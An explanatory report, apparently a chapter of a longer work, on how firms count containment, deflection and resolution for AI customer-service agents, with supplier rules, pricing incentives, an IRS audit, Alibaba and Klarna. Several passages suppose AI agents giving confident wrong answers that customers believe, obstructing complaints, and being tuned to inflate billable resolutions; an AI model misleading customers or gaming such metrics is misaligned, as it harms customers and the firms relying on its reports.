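Complaints are much better at showing how a service fails than how often it fails. The China Consumers Association handled 985,928 complaints of all kinds in the first half of 2026, about 1% fewer than a year earlier, according to China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026). Among these, the association noted a marked increase in complaints about AI customer service and general-purpose AI tools. People complained that firms did not keep promises made by AI agents, that answers were inaccurate, and that it was hard to reach a person.

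The individual cases are detailed enough for a firm to act on. One woman's smart lock failed and shut her family and a six-month-old baby out of their home. She called the manufacturer's hotline, could reach only a robot, waited about 50 minutes and then paid for a locksmith. Her call counts as contained by the usual definition. Another customer paid a deposit on a used car after an AI agent told him that the price included transfer and registration fees. He learned that it didn't when a salesperson asked for another 1,000 yuan. Until then, like the retailer's 8,000, he had no reason to complain.

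These reports cannot establish a failure rate without the number of conversations that AI agents handled. If conversations tripled while complaints doubled, complaints per conversation would fall by a third. China Daily gives neither number. The US consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB, has similarly used complaints to identify faults, such as circular answers that send bank customers back to a list of frequently asked questions.

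### When AI writes the complaint

AI tools also make complaining easier, which raises the share of customers who complain. If that share doubled at the retailer, complaints would go from 600 to 1,200 a month with no change in the service. Something similar may be happening at public complaints bodies. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 in 2025, up 54% in a year. The office believes that AI tools caused part of the rise by suggesting the Ombudsman to people looking for help, but its *Annual Report 2025* also gives other possible reasons, including greater awareness of citizens' rights.

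Complaints to the EU's data protection supervisor rose more steeply, from 555 to 2,725, and the supervisor linked the rise to AI-based tools, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. Most of the complaints were inadmissible, so the increase is poor evidence that the organisations it supervises behaved worse. In Britain, Rosenbaum's *Generative complaints* collected monthly figures from a dozen complaints bodies and found a broad increase. None of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's part in it, and Rosenbaum calls the evidence circumstantial. But a simultaneous rise at bodies that deal with pensions, housing and legal services fits a common cause, such as complaining becoming easier, better than a separate decline in each service.

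The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) examined a small sample of the replies people sent after its initial assessment of their case, and estimated that AI had contributed to as many as 35% of them. AI made some replies clearer, but others cited rules that don't exist. Heavy use of AI also seemed to make people less willing to accept the initial assessment. Yet the ombudsman was receiving very few complaints about financial firms' own use of AI. The firms' systems may work well, or few of the customers they serve badly may get as far as an ombudsman.

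AI therefore probably raises complaint counts even when service has not worsened, though nobody has measured by how much. An AI agent that obstructs complaints lowers the count. A firm's count could stay steady because these two effects offset each other, so the firm needs to find out what share of its own dissatisfied customers complain.

### Finding the customers who left

A survey that reaches only customers who finish the interaction cannot show how many badly served customers never complain. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service* describes a disagreement about this with the IRS, the US tax authority. The Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, asked the agency to track calls that disconnect while a taxpayer is speaking to an employee. The IRS replied that it counts callers who hang up before reaching anyone, but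 cannot reliably tell why a call drops once they have reached an employee without extensive manual review. The Advocate then proposed asking callers at the start whether they would take a survey and how to reach them, so that they could respond even if the call dropped. The IRS did not adopt the recommendation.

The IRS said that it invites a "statistically valid sample" of callers to give feedback at the end of their calls. The Taxpayer Advocate Service objected that this process misses unsuccessful contacts in particular. The IRS's chatbots have a similar gap because the survey link appears at the end of the chat.

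A firm can close this gap by following up with a sample of customers. The firm first lists all finished conversations, including those that timed out or disconnected, and sorts them by how they ended. Suppose 15,000 of the retailer's 70,000 contained conversations ended when the customer stopped replying, and that 11,000 of these customers had given up while 4,000 had what they needed. The other 55,000 customers signed off normally, but 1,000 of them had also given up.

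The retailer then randomly selects 600 conversations from each group and contacts the customers through another channel, such as the phone, since someone who abandoned a chat may ignore a message in the same chat window. It tries several times, and asks whether the problem is solved before asking how satisfied the customer was. The retailer needs contact details and permission to do this, so the Advocate's idea of asking at the start is useful.

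Finally, it weights the answers. The retailer deliberately oversampled the broken-off conversations, so each answer from that group must represent fewer customers.

| How the conversation ended | Conversations | Answers from 600 contacted | Answers "not solved" | Customers each answer represents | Estimated customers not helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer stopped replying | 15,000 | 240 | 176 | 62.5 | 11,000 |
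| Customer signed off | 55,000 | 330 | 6 | 166.7 | 1,000 |
| Total | 70,000 | 570 | 182 | | 12,000 |

Weighting corrects the share of customers who still had a problem from 32% (182 out of 570) to 17%. The result is exactly right because the example has no random error. In a real sample of this size, chance could move the estimate of 12,000 by about 1,200 in either direction. Any weighted estimate can also be wrong if the customers who answer differ from the rest of their group.

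The retailer can use the same calls to estimate what share of dissatisfied customers complain. If 9 of the 182 say they did, the share is about 5%. Nine people are too few for a precise figure, but the result would still show that the 72% from the household survey does not apply to this retailer.

The 8,000 customers who believe a wrong answer would tell the caller that their problem was solved. To find them, the retailer has to check its agent's answers against its own rules. It can do this for all 600 sampled conversations in which the customer signed off, even if the customer doesn't answer the phone. About 87 of the 600 would contain a wrong answer, which scales up to roughly 8,000 of the 55,000.

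## What do containment and resolution rates count?

Phoning customers and checking answers against the returns policy takes time. The software that runs an AI agent can produce a figure from every conversation at once, including those with customers who ignore surveys. But the software records only messages and transfers, so somebody has to write a rule for counting successes and failures. These rules differ so much that suppliers' headline figures are hard to compare. The supplier Intercom, now named Fin after its AI agent, says the agent resolves 76% of queries on average without a human, according to Dina (2026), in *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*. Salesforce, the business-software company that completed its purchase of Intercom in September 2026, says its own agent has resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its help site. The six-percentage-point gap could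 come from differences in the agents, the customers or the definitions.

### Containment under other names

The containment rate, 70% at the retailer, is the share of conversations that end without reaching an employee. This measure often goes by other names. Workato's support agent documentation, *AgentX Support*, describes the self-service rate as the percentage of conversations resolved without a handover, but its formula divides conversations without a handover by all conversations, so it doesn't measure whether the agent solved anything. Re:amaze's *How AI Agent Resolutions Are Counted and Billed* calls any conversation that the AI agent handles entirely, without escalating it, a "resolution". By either definition, all 70,000 of the retailer's contained conversations count as successes.

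"Deflection" usually means keeping a contact away from employees. Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes* counts a conversation as deflected if the agent resolved it, if the customer left before getting an answer, or if the customer left after reacting negatively to the last answer. A customer who types "that's wrong" and closes the window therefore raises the deflection rate. All 70,000 conversations also count as deflected, but Fin reports resolutions separately, so a manager can subtract them to find how many customers left without one.

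Salesforce's *Monitor Agent Metrics and Scores*, a training unit, defines deflection in two ways. It describes the deflection rate as the share of sessions that ended without escalation, but a chart on the same page labels a session "deflected" only if it ended at the user's request. In the unit's example, a fictional resort has a deflection rate of 38%, an escalation rate of 42% and an abandonment rate of 27%. If deflection means no escalation, the first two figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 80%. If each session has one outcome, as in the chart, the three figures should add up to no more than 100%, but they add up to 107%. A manager could not tell from figures like these how many customers got help.

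Microsoft acknowledges in its documentation that each organisation defines deflection differently. Microsoft itself counts a session as resolved if the agent asks "Did that answer your question?" and the customer doesn't reply. If the customer leaves before the agent asks, Microsoft counts the session as abandoned an hour after it began.

### What suppliers accept as a resolution

A resolution rate is supposed to leave out the failures that containment includes. How well it does so depends largely on what the supplier assumes about customers who stop replying.

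Intercom counts a resolution as confirmed if the customer responds to the agent's last answer with something like "Ok thanks", and as assumed if the customer leaves after that answer without asking for more help. It acknowledges that an assumed resolution can be a customer who left frustrated with the answer, unless the agent detected the frustration and transferred the conversation. Silence after a clarifying question doesn't count as a resolution. But if a customer asks for a person and then goes quiet when the agent requests information the firm has set it to collect before a transfer, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

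Intercom's billing rules don't state how long the customer must stay silent. *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a user's post on the company's forum, puts it at 24 hours. If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period, Intercom cancels the resolution. The rule doesn't mention customers who start a new conversation or phone instead.

Zendesk, another supplier of customer service software, introduced rules on 18 May 2026 under which the system waits 72 hours. If the customer has not followed up by then, a language model assesses from the conversation whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Only conversations that pass, called "verified resolutions", use up the firm's allowance. Those that fail are called "contained resolutions". This is a better test than silence alone because the model can detect an answer that had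 nothing to do with the question. But it assesses only the text of the conversation, so a confident wrong answer followed by thanks may still pass.

Not every Zendesk client has these rules yet. Zendesk's *Documentation resources for understanding automated resolution usage* describes older and newer pricing models side by side. Zendesk's 2024 pricing also combined a 72-hour wait with an AI check. If a scripted reply suggested help articles, the conversation counted only if the customer clicked on at least one, but no click was needed if the AI wrote the reply.

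Salesforce uses fixed rules and a time limit to decide whether its prepackaged Help Agent has resolved an inquiry. Prasad Raje, who leads product development for its service agents, explained the rules to Martin in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. A conversation must have at least two turns of messages, and the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative. It must also end without a transfer to an employee, unless the final feedback is explicitly positive. If the customer says nothing more, Salesforce counts the inquiry as resolved after two hours in a messaging channel or ten minutes on the phone. When Martin asked whether this includes someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce has "no visibility into why or what they do next".

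Salesforce doesn't always classify sessions the same way when a customer stops replying. Its training unit classifies sessions that time out after two hours as abandoned. On its help site, Salesforce counts a session as abandoned only if the customer leaves before asking a question, and as resolved if the conversation ends without a handoff to a human. It separately tracks resolutions that customers confirm, which would be more informative. The 70% in its announcement probably includes resolutions that customers didn't confirm, although the announcement doesn't define the figure.

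According to Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, the company agrees with each client in advance on what counts as a resolution, and usually doesn't charge if a case is unresolved or escalated. A client can ask for a strict definition, but its resolution rate may not be comparable with anyone else's. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer and a favourable verdict from Atlassian's own AI judge.

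| Supplier | Who or what decides | Does silence count as a resolution? | How long the system waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom | Fixed rules in its software | Yes, if the agent's last message was an answer | Not stated in its billing rules |
| Zendesk (since May 2026) | A language model that reads the conversation | Yes, as "verified" if the model approves and "contained" if it doesn't | 72 hours |
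| Salesforce Help Agent | Fixed rules in its software | Yes, after at least two turns | Two hours for messaging, ten minutes for voice |
| Sierra | Criteria agreed with each client | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |

The invented retailer can show how much these rules differ. Suppose all 55,000 customers who signed off said thanks, including the 1,000 who had given up. Of the 15,000 who stopped replying, 12,000 left after an answer and 3,000 left after a clarifying question, all of whom had given up. Every conversation had at least two turns, and nobody returned to the same one. Suppose also that Zendesk's language model approves every solved case and every wrong answer that the customer believed, but rejects 10,000 of the 12,000 conversations in which the customer gave up. These approval and rejection figures are a guess, not a measurement of the model's performance.

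| Rule | Counted as successes | Problem solved | Customer believes a wrong answer | Customer gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment, self-service, or Fin's deflection | 70,000 | 50,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Salesforce Help Agent's resolution | 70,000 | 50,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Intercom's resolution | 67,000 | 50,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| Zendesk's verified resolution | 60,000 | 50,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
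| Only resolutions that customers confirm | 55,000 | 46,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 |

The stricter rules exclude many of the customers who gave up, but they all still count the 8,000 who believe a wrong answer. Requiring confirmation also excludes 4,000 customers whose problems the agent solved but who left without saying so. It would exclude many more in a real service, because many satisfied customers don't say thanks.

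### How the denominator changes the rate

Intercom changed the denominator of its resolution rate in the summer of 2026. Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* gives the example of a firm whose agent was active in 750 conversations in a month. The agent resolved 250 of them and had no opportunity to answer in another 250, for instance because the firm had told it to pass certain topics to employees. The old resolution rate was 250 out of 750, or 33%. The new rate leaves out the conversations that the agent couldn't answer, so it is 250 out of 500, or 50%. The change doesn't affect the number of resolutions or the firm's bill.

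The new denominator is a reasonable way to judge an agent on the cases it was allowed to handle, but a firm can raise the rate by sending the hardest topics straight to employees, which can also raise satisfaction scores. Doing so doesn't raise Intercom's automation rate, which divides resolved conversations by all conversations. In Sher's example, the automation rate is 25% both before and after the change.

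Suppose 10,000 of the retailer's 30,000 escalated conversations concern topics that the agent isn't allowed to handle. By Intercom's definition, the agent resolves 67% of all conversations, but it actually solves 50%. Of the conversations it is allowed to handle, it resolves 74% by that definition and actually solves 56%. The retailer should check which definition each report uses before it compares rates, because Intercom has calculated the new rate only back to October 2025, and custom reports that clients set up before the change still use the old one.

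### Paying per resolution

These rules also determine what firms pay. Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution, and Salesforce charges $2 per resolution by its Help Agent. Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* cites a survey of 830 software decision makers from the first half of 2026, which found that 18.7% of enterprises used some form of outcome-based pricing. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* reports that Oracle, HubSpot and Pegasystems are promoting similar models, and predicts haggling over definitions.

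Sierra argues that this pricing gives supplier and client the same goal, because the supplier is paid only for completed tasks. The argument is strongest against the older yearly fee for each employee who uses the software. A supplier paid that way can lose revenue when its AI agent works well, because its client needs fewer employees. Paying per resolution is also better for clients than paying for every conversation, including the useless ones. Intercom staff add, in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, that clients can review what Fin resolved and judge its value themselves.

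The strength of this argument depends on how the contract defines a resolution. If a customer's silence counts as one, the supplier earns the same fee whether the customer got a solution or gave up. Under Salesforce's rule, the retailer would pay $140,000 a month, including $40,000 for 20,000 conversations that left the customer without a solution. Under Intercom's rule, it would pay $66,330, including $16,830 for 17,000 such conversations.

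The incentive to improve the agent can also be weak. If the agent solved the problems of all 12,000 customers who now give up, the retailer's bill from Salesforce would not change. If the agent made employees harder to reach and 5,000 more customers gave up instead of asking for one, the bill would rise by $10,000. As with satisfaction scores, this could happen without anyone planning it, if engineers keep whichever version of the agent produces more resolutions. Suppliers do have reasons to limit this, since a client who reads the transcripts may cancel. Intercom also has Fin transfer customers who show frustration, and doesn't charge for those transfers.

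Errors can favour the client too. Salesforce doesn't charge when a customer gives no feedback and moves to an employee, even if the agent has already done much of the work. But Intercom charges $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the client designed to end in a transfer. A supplier's bill is therefore a poor measure of how many problems were solved.

*Salesforce's new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right* welcomes the simpler pricing but warns that once money depends on a measure, it becomes a target and invites gaming. It advises buyers to specify in the contract what counts as a resolution and who measures it. Salesforce told Martin that in a dispute it can provide transcripts so a client can check whether it applied its rules correctly. The transcripts would prove that a conversation had two turns, but not that the customer's problem was solved.

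At an event in May 2025, Intercom wrongly said that it would not bill for a conversation if an employee replied after Fin had answered. It corrected this after a forum user raised the matter in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025). Intercom counts a conversation as resolved unless the customer asks for more help, so a client can still pay for a resolution when an employee steps in to fix a poor answer. Under its newer rules, Zendesk reduces this problem by charging only for conversations that its language model approves, but it supplies both the agent and the model that evaluates the conversations. A client can protect itself by checking a random sample of the resolutions it pays for.

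### The IRS audit

Resolution figures can also be unreliable when no supplier profits from them. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the US Treasury's inspector for tax administration, examined chat services that the IRS runs for people with unpaid taxes or late returns. Taxpayers begin with a chatbot that gives preprogrammed replies, without generative AI, and can then ask for a live chat with an employee. The audit's resolution figures cover only the chats meant for employees, so they are evidence about record-keeping, not about how well AI agents perform.

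When a live chat with the IRS ends, the employee must choose one of three codes. "Resolved or deflected" covers taxpayers whose question the employee answered and those whom the employee referred to another part of the IRS. "Disconnected" means that someone left or the connection failed. "Referred to ACS" means that the employee told the taxpayer to phone the Automated Collection System, the part of the IRS that runs the chats. A referral to another department therefore counts as a success, but a referral to the collection system's own phone line counts as a failure. Nobody can tell from the codes in how many of the successful chats the employee answered the taxpayer's question.

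| Recorded outcome, February 2023 to December 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved or deflected | 290,181 | 46% |
| Abandoned before an employee joined | 136,838 | 22% |
| Disconnected | 127,288 | 20% |
| Referred to ACS | 81,377 | 13% |
| Total (shares do not add up to 100% because of rounding) | 635,684 | |

The IRS leaves abandoned chats out of its analysis. TIGTA included them and found that 54% of chats were unresolved, compared with 42% without them. Including them is fairer to taxpayers, because someone who leaves before an employee joins has not had an answer from one.

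The totals didn't match either. The reports contained 635,684 resolution codes for 613,056 live chats, because employees had given some chats more than one code and others none. If the 22,628 extra codes were all duplicates, the unresolved share would be between 53% and 56%, so the mismatch alone makes little difference. But missing and extra codes partly cancel out in the total, so the number of wrong records could be much larger. Managers knew about the mismatch but had not investigated it.

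One report showed an IRS employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allowed only three. IRS technicians suspected that employees had left finished chats open, which distorted the handling times on which the figure was based. In April 2025 the IRS limited employees to one chat at a time, but reports from that autumn showed some handling as many as 11 at once.

The auditors also tested the chatbot's replies. They followed 206 paths through its menus and found 29 inadequate responses, such as a broken link or a form without instructions. They also typed in 53 terms, 44 of which the chatbot either failed to recognise or answered poorly. "Debit Card" brought back the opening options, and other terms returned programming code. Because the auditors chose the terms, this is not the failure rate for real taxpayers, but they did find specific faults that the IRS could fix.

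The chatbot ended some sessions with a two-question survey and thanked taxpayers for feedback that would help improve the service. IRS officials told TIGTA that they did not collect or review the answers. The IRS had made the live chat permanent in June 2025 without assessing how well it worked. It agreed with all nine of the auditors' recommendations, including one to ensure that every chat gets exactly one code.

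### What containment is good for

Containment is useful for planning staffing levels. The retailer needs enough employees for the 30,000 conversations that reach them each month, whatever happens in the other 70,000. Rasa's *How to Measure AI Agent Performance in the Contact Center* recommends deflection for tracking how much an AI agent handles, how much it might save and whether escalations are rising. It also warns that a customer who asks for an employee, can't reach one and leaves frustrated is counted as deflected.

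Containment can overstate how much work an agent saves. Tableau, which makes the software Salesforce uses to monitor its help site, reports that the site's agent handled more than a million requests with a resolution rate of nearly 80%. Over the same period, support cases fell by only 5%, while traffic to the site rose by 2%. Without the agent, many of these customers would probably have read a help article, so their conversations saved employees no work. Others may have contacted the firm again later. To measure workload, a firm should also count the cases that reach employees through every channel. IRS officials attributed a fall in phone demand to their chatbots, but TIGTA found that the agency had no analysis to support this.

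A company that uses containment as a target for quality can meet the target by making service worse. Salesforce's *Help Agent* reports the company's goal of raising its resolution rate from 70% to 80% by the end of the year. Since its help site counts a conversation without a handoff as resolved, Salesforce could reach that goal by solving more problems or by making employees harder to reach. Salesforce says that it has always tried to make reaching a person easy, and it separately tracks customers who ask for one immediately. Another company might make employees harder to reach. If the retailer hid its transfer button and half of the 30,000 customers who now reach an employee gave up, containment would rise from 70% to 85%. If it instead solved the problems of the 12,000 customers who now give up, containment would stay at 70%, because those customers already count as contained.

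## Can later events show whether the problem was solved?

An unsolved problem often leads to a later event, such as a phone call from the customer, a reopened case, or a promised refund that fails to arrive. A firm can look for these events days or weeks after a conversation instead of guessing what the customer's silence meant. They can reveal failures that count as successes in the containment rate, but the firm has to connect each event to the right conversation, and some failures never lead to an event it can see.

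### Building a repeat-contact rate

In *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?*, Angselius Schönbeck advises firms to calculate a first repeat-contact rate by counting how many callers ring back about the same issue within 48 or 72 hours of the AI agent handling their call without transferring it to a person. Each step of this calculation involves a choice that can change the result.

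The firm first has to recognise the same customer in every channel. Someone who gives up on the chat may phone, send an email or walk into a shop, and each channel may have its own software and customer numbers. The firm can match contacts by account, order number, phone number or email address. Any contact it can't match isn't counted in the rate, so the firm should also report how many contacts it couldn't match.

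Next, the firm has to decide which later contacts are about the same problem. If it counts all of them, it will record a failure when a customer returns about a different order. Counting only contacts with the same topic label would miss a customer who first asked where a parcel was and now wants a refund for it, but matching on the order number would catch this. For problems without an order number, a person or a language model can read both conversations and decide whether the problem is the same, and the firm can check a sample of those decisions by hand.

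The period for counting repeat contacts should depend on the problem. A customer whose password reset failed knows within minutes. If a refund takes five to seven business days, a customer who never gets it has no reason to return within 72 hours, so the firm should start counting on the day the refund is due. Longer periods catch more failures but also more unrelated contacts, and they delay the result. A team that rewrites its agent's instructions every week will replace each version before it knows that version's one-week rate of repeat contacts.

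Finally, the firm should leave out contacts that the agent asked for, such as a photo of a damaged item that the customer could take only at home. This exception needs to be narrow, because an agent that told everyone to "contact us again if this doesn't work" would otherwise have a repeat-contact rate of zero. Angselius Schönbeck treats a billing dispute as unresolved if the caller was told to ring back during business hours.

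### The retailer's returning customers

Suppose the invented retailer links all its channels and counts returns within a week.

| True outcome | Customers | Share who return | Customers who return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | 50,000 | 5% | 2,500 |
| Customer gave up | 12,000 | 50% | 6,000 |
| Customer believed a wrong answer | 8,000 | 40% | 3,200 |
| Total | 70,000 | 16.7% | 11,700 |

If the retailer assumes that every customer who doesn't come back had their problem solved, it will report a resolution rate of 83%, when the true rate is 71%. It will count 2,500 customers as failures even though the agent had solved their problem. They may have come back for reassurance that a refund was coming. The retailer will also miss 10,800 of the 20,000 actual failures, because those customers went elsewhere, gave up or had not yet discovered the error.

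The result looks even better if the retailer measures less. Suppose that 1% of the customers whose problems were solved return within one day, as do 25% of those who gave up and 5% of those who believed a wrong answer. Suppose also that 60% of the customers who return do so by phone.

| What the retailer counts | Customers who return | Repeat-contact rate | Implied resolution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
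| All channels, one week | 11,700 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Chat only, one week | 4,680 | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| All channels, one day | 3,900 | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| Chat only, one day | 1,560 | 2.2% | 97.8% |

The service is identical in all four rows. A repeat-contact rate therefore means little unless the firm states the period and the channels.

The retailer can correct its estimate if it knows how often each kind of customer returns. Let *s* be the share of problems solved, *a* the share of customers with solved problems who return, and *b* the share of the others who return. The repeat-contact rate *r* is then *a* × *s* + *b* × (1 − *s*), which rearranges to:

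***s* = (*b* − *r*) / (*b* − *a*)**

Here *a* is 5%, and *b* is 46%, since 9,200 of the 20,000 unsuccessful customers returned. The formula gives (0.46 − 0.167) / (0.46 − 0.05), or 71%, which is correct. The retailer phoned a random sample of customers and checked their answers, so it could estimate *a* and *b* by looking up which of them later came back. The estimate of *b* has to be accurate, because the formula gives 67% with an estimate of 40% and 79% with an estimate of 60%.

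Both shares can also change when the agent changes. For example, a more persuasive version might lead 6,000 customers who would have given up to believe a wrong answer instead. They would be less likely to return, so the repeat-contact rate would fall from 16.7% to 15.9% even though the agent solved no more problems.

### Ratings and repeat contacts at Alibaba

Repeat contacts are most useful alongside another measure, because the reasons the two disagree can be informative. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 Alibaba employees with less than a year's experience who handled returns, refunds and similar matters on Taobao. For four weeks from 23 January 2024, Alibaba gave about half of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. The employees could send, edit or ignore its suggestions, whereas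 in the separate Taobao experiment on autonomous agents, AI dealt with customers directly.

Alibaba judges whether a problem was resolved by checking whether the customer comes back about the same issue within three days. Customers did so after 38% of the chats, which shows that repeat contacts can be common even when people do the work. Employees with the assistant identified problems 7.9% faster, and their average rating rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The repeat-contact rate didn't change, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a change of much more than 0.4 percentage points in either direction.

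Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules still determined which solutions employees could offer when they used the assistant. Customers therefore got the same outcomes in a somewhat quicker and more pleasant conversation. A manager who looked only at ratings might have concluded that AI was solving more problems, but would have missed the small improvement in the conversation by looking only at repeat contacts. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, whereas Alibaba could check for a repeat contact after every chat.

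The researchers also divided employees into fifths by their ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. In the top fifth, access to the assistant lowered ratings by 0.28 points and raised the repeat-contact rate by 0.9 percentage points. The researchers estimated that using the assistant in every chat would raise this group's rate of repeat contact within ten minutes by 3.5 percentage points, while the effect between ten minutes and three days was small and could have been chance. These employees also spent longer in other customers' chats and replied more slowly. A firm that reports early and late repeat contacts separately can tell which problem to fix, because a customer who returns within minutes may have had a conversation that broke down, while one who returns two days later is more likely to have been given a solution that failed.

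These group results are weaker evidence than the averages. After a lucky or unlucky month, employees' ratings tend to move back toward their usual level, with or without AI. The controls listed for the analysis don't include a separate time trend for each fifth. The estimated gain for the bottom fifth (0.81 points) is almost the same as the raw rise in those employees' ratings (0.80), as if similar employees without the assistant had not recovered at all. Some of the apparent harm to the best employees may therefore be their ratings returning to normal.

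### Checking what the firm promised

A firm doesn't have to rely on customers coming back if its own records show what happened. Angselius Schönbeck recommends asking whether the AI agent took the action the customer needed or only told them it was possible. For instance, if a customer wanted to change a delivery address, the firm can look up whether the address changed.

The firm lists every promise the agent made, with the amount and due date. After that date, it checks for the result in a system that the agent doesn't write to. For a refund, the agent's log shows only that the agent requested the payment. The order system shows that the firm accepted the request, and the payment provider's records show whether the money went out. A refund can fail at any of these points, for example because the customer's card has expired.

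| Customer's problem | Where the firm can check | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | Payment provider's records | Whether the amount was right |
| Changed booking | Booking system | Whether it was the change the customer wanted |
| Missing parcel | Courier's tracking data | Whether a parcel marked as delivered arrived |
| Cancelled subscription | Later charges to the account | Whether the customer wanted to cancel or only to pause |
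| Advice on the returns policy | The policy and the date of the order | Whether the customer understood the answer |
| Help with a faulty device | Usually nowhere, unless the device reports to the firm | Whether it works |

Records are most useful for checking whether a promised action happened, and least useful for checking advice. If an agent wrongly tells a customer that the returns period is 30 days, a search for broken promises won't find the error, because the agent promised nothing. The retailer could still catch it by comparing the answer with the policy and the order date. For other advice, such as which of two kettles is quieter, the only check may be an expert's opinion.

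Suppose that 3,000 of the retailer's 8,000 wrongly reassured customers believe the agent sent a refund when it didn't, and that the other 5,000 got wrong advice. The retailer could identify all 3,000 from its payment records. If 40% of them contact the retailer again within a week, like the rest of the group, 1,200 are already counted among the repeat contacts, and the records add 1,800 new cases. The retailer would then know of 11,000 of its 20,000 failures, up from 9,200.

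Employees sometimes reverse an agent's action, which can also reveal errors that few customers would return to report, such as a refund the firm didn't owe. Some reversals only mean that the customer changed their mind, so the firm needs to record the reason for each one. A reopened case suggests that an earlier solution failed. But if the software doesn't let customers reply to a closed case, they have to start a new one, and the firm will count no reopened cases.

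A payment dispute, in which a customer asks their bank or card issuer to take a payment back from the seller, is a clearer sign of trouble. A customer may file one after the agent refuses a refund or promises one that doesn't arrive. But disputes can come months later, are possible only for some kinds of payment, and are sometimes about fraud that has nothing to do with the agent. They are more useful for deciding which earlier conversations to read than for scoring the agent.

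### When customers leave or spend less

Firms care about cancellations and later spending because bad service costs them money when customers leave or buy less. But these are poor measures of a single conversation, since customers also leave over prices, products and competitors, or because they no longer need what the firm sells.

Suppose that 3% of the retailer's customers with solved problems stop buying within three months, compared with 5% of those with unsolved problems. The retailer loses 1,500 of the first 50,000 and 1,000 of the other 20,000, so 60% of the customers it loses had their problems solved. Halving the agent's failures would reduce the total loss from 3.6% of the 70,000 customers to 3.3%. That improvement would help 10,000 people a month, but the retailer would have to wait three months to see it, and a small price rise could drive away enough customers to hide it.

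Comparing customers who used the agent with those who didn't makes it even harder to tell what the agent caused. People who contact a firm usually have a problem, which may make them more likely to leave whatever the agent does. They may also be frequent buyers, who have more orders that can go wrong and spend more than average even after a bad experience. Comparing customers with the same problem and similar past spending helps, but those who chose the agent may still differ from those who asked for a person.

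### Klarna's repeat inquiries

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, has made one of the most widely reported claims about repeat contacts. It launched an AI assistant in February 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported the first results that month, based on a press release. According to *Klarna*, a page by OpenAI, which supplied the language model, the assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's service chats. The page also reports that the assistant matched employees on customer satisfaction and that its greater accuracy led to "a 25% drop in repeat inquiries".

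The page omits how long Klarna waited for customers to return, whether it counted phone calls, and what it compared the assistant with. If it compared the assistant with employees, a difference in case mix (the mix of easy and hard problems) could produce the drop without any gain in accuracy. Suppose 10% of customers with easy questions return and 30% of those with hard ones, whoever serves them. If two-thirds of questions are easy, employees who answer everything would have a repeat-contact rate of 16.7%. An AI agent that takes only the easy ones would have a rate of 10%, which is 40% lower. Leggett, an analyst quoted by CX Dive, said many of the questions Klarna gets are repetitive and fairly simple.

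A fall in repeat inquiries across the whole company would be better evidence, because moving easy cases from employees to the assistant would not cause it. But customers who used the assistant near the end of its first month had little time to come back. In May 2025, according to CX Dive, Klarna was still citing a 25% decrease "since launch", again without defining it, so the claim may have held up over a longer period.

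That same month, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". The full interview, in The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), describes a pilot with two remote customer service employees. Klarna hoped that such workers would eventually replace the few thousand people it employed through outside firms. It had never stopped using human staff, and Siemiatkowski still expected AI to shrink the workforce. The change was smaller than the apparent turnaround Fortune (2025) described. March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, reported that he had since clarified his remarks.

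Siemiatkowski's admission matters because he had good reason to defend the strategy. But he gave no measurement, and he didn't distinguish the AI assistant from outsourced human support. In the same month, Klarna reported that satisfaction had stayed steady while customer service costs per transaction fell from $0.32 to $0.19 in two years, according to CX Dive. Both statements could be true, since average ratings can stay steady while service gets worse for the minority of customers with difficult problems.

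The savings are also hard to attribute to the assistant. Klarna's spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024, according to Fintech Takes, a newsletter that examined the company's filing for its stock market listing. More than half of that fall came before the assistant launched.

Klarna has since expanded its use of AI while still promising a person to customers who want one. In September 2025, Siemiatkowski said in Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) that the company had spent six months correcting its course. Two months later, he credited the assistant with doing the work of 853 full-time employees, up from 700 at the start of the year, and saving $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees*. *Klarna Strategy Playbook 2026*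 (2026), by the consultancy WhiteSight, puts the assistant's share of service chats at 80%, with no fall in satisfaction. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early Users* reports that in November 2026 Klarna began testing another assistant, which helps with shopping, bookings and returns. These figures measure how much work AI does at Klarna and how much it saves, but not how many customers got what they needed.

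### Commonwealth Bank's disputed calls

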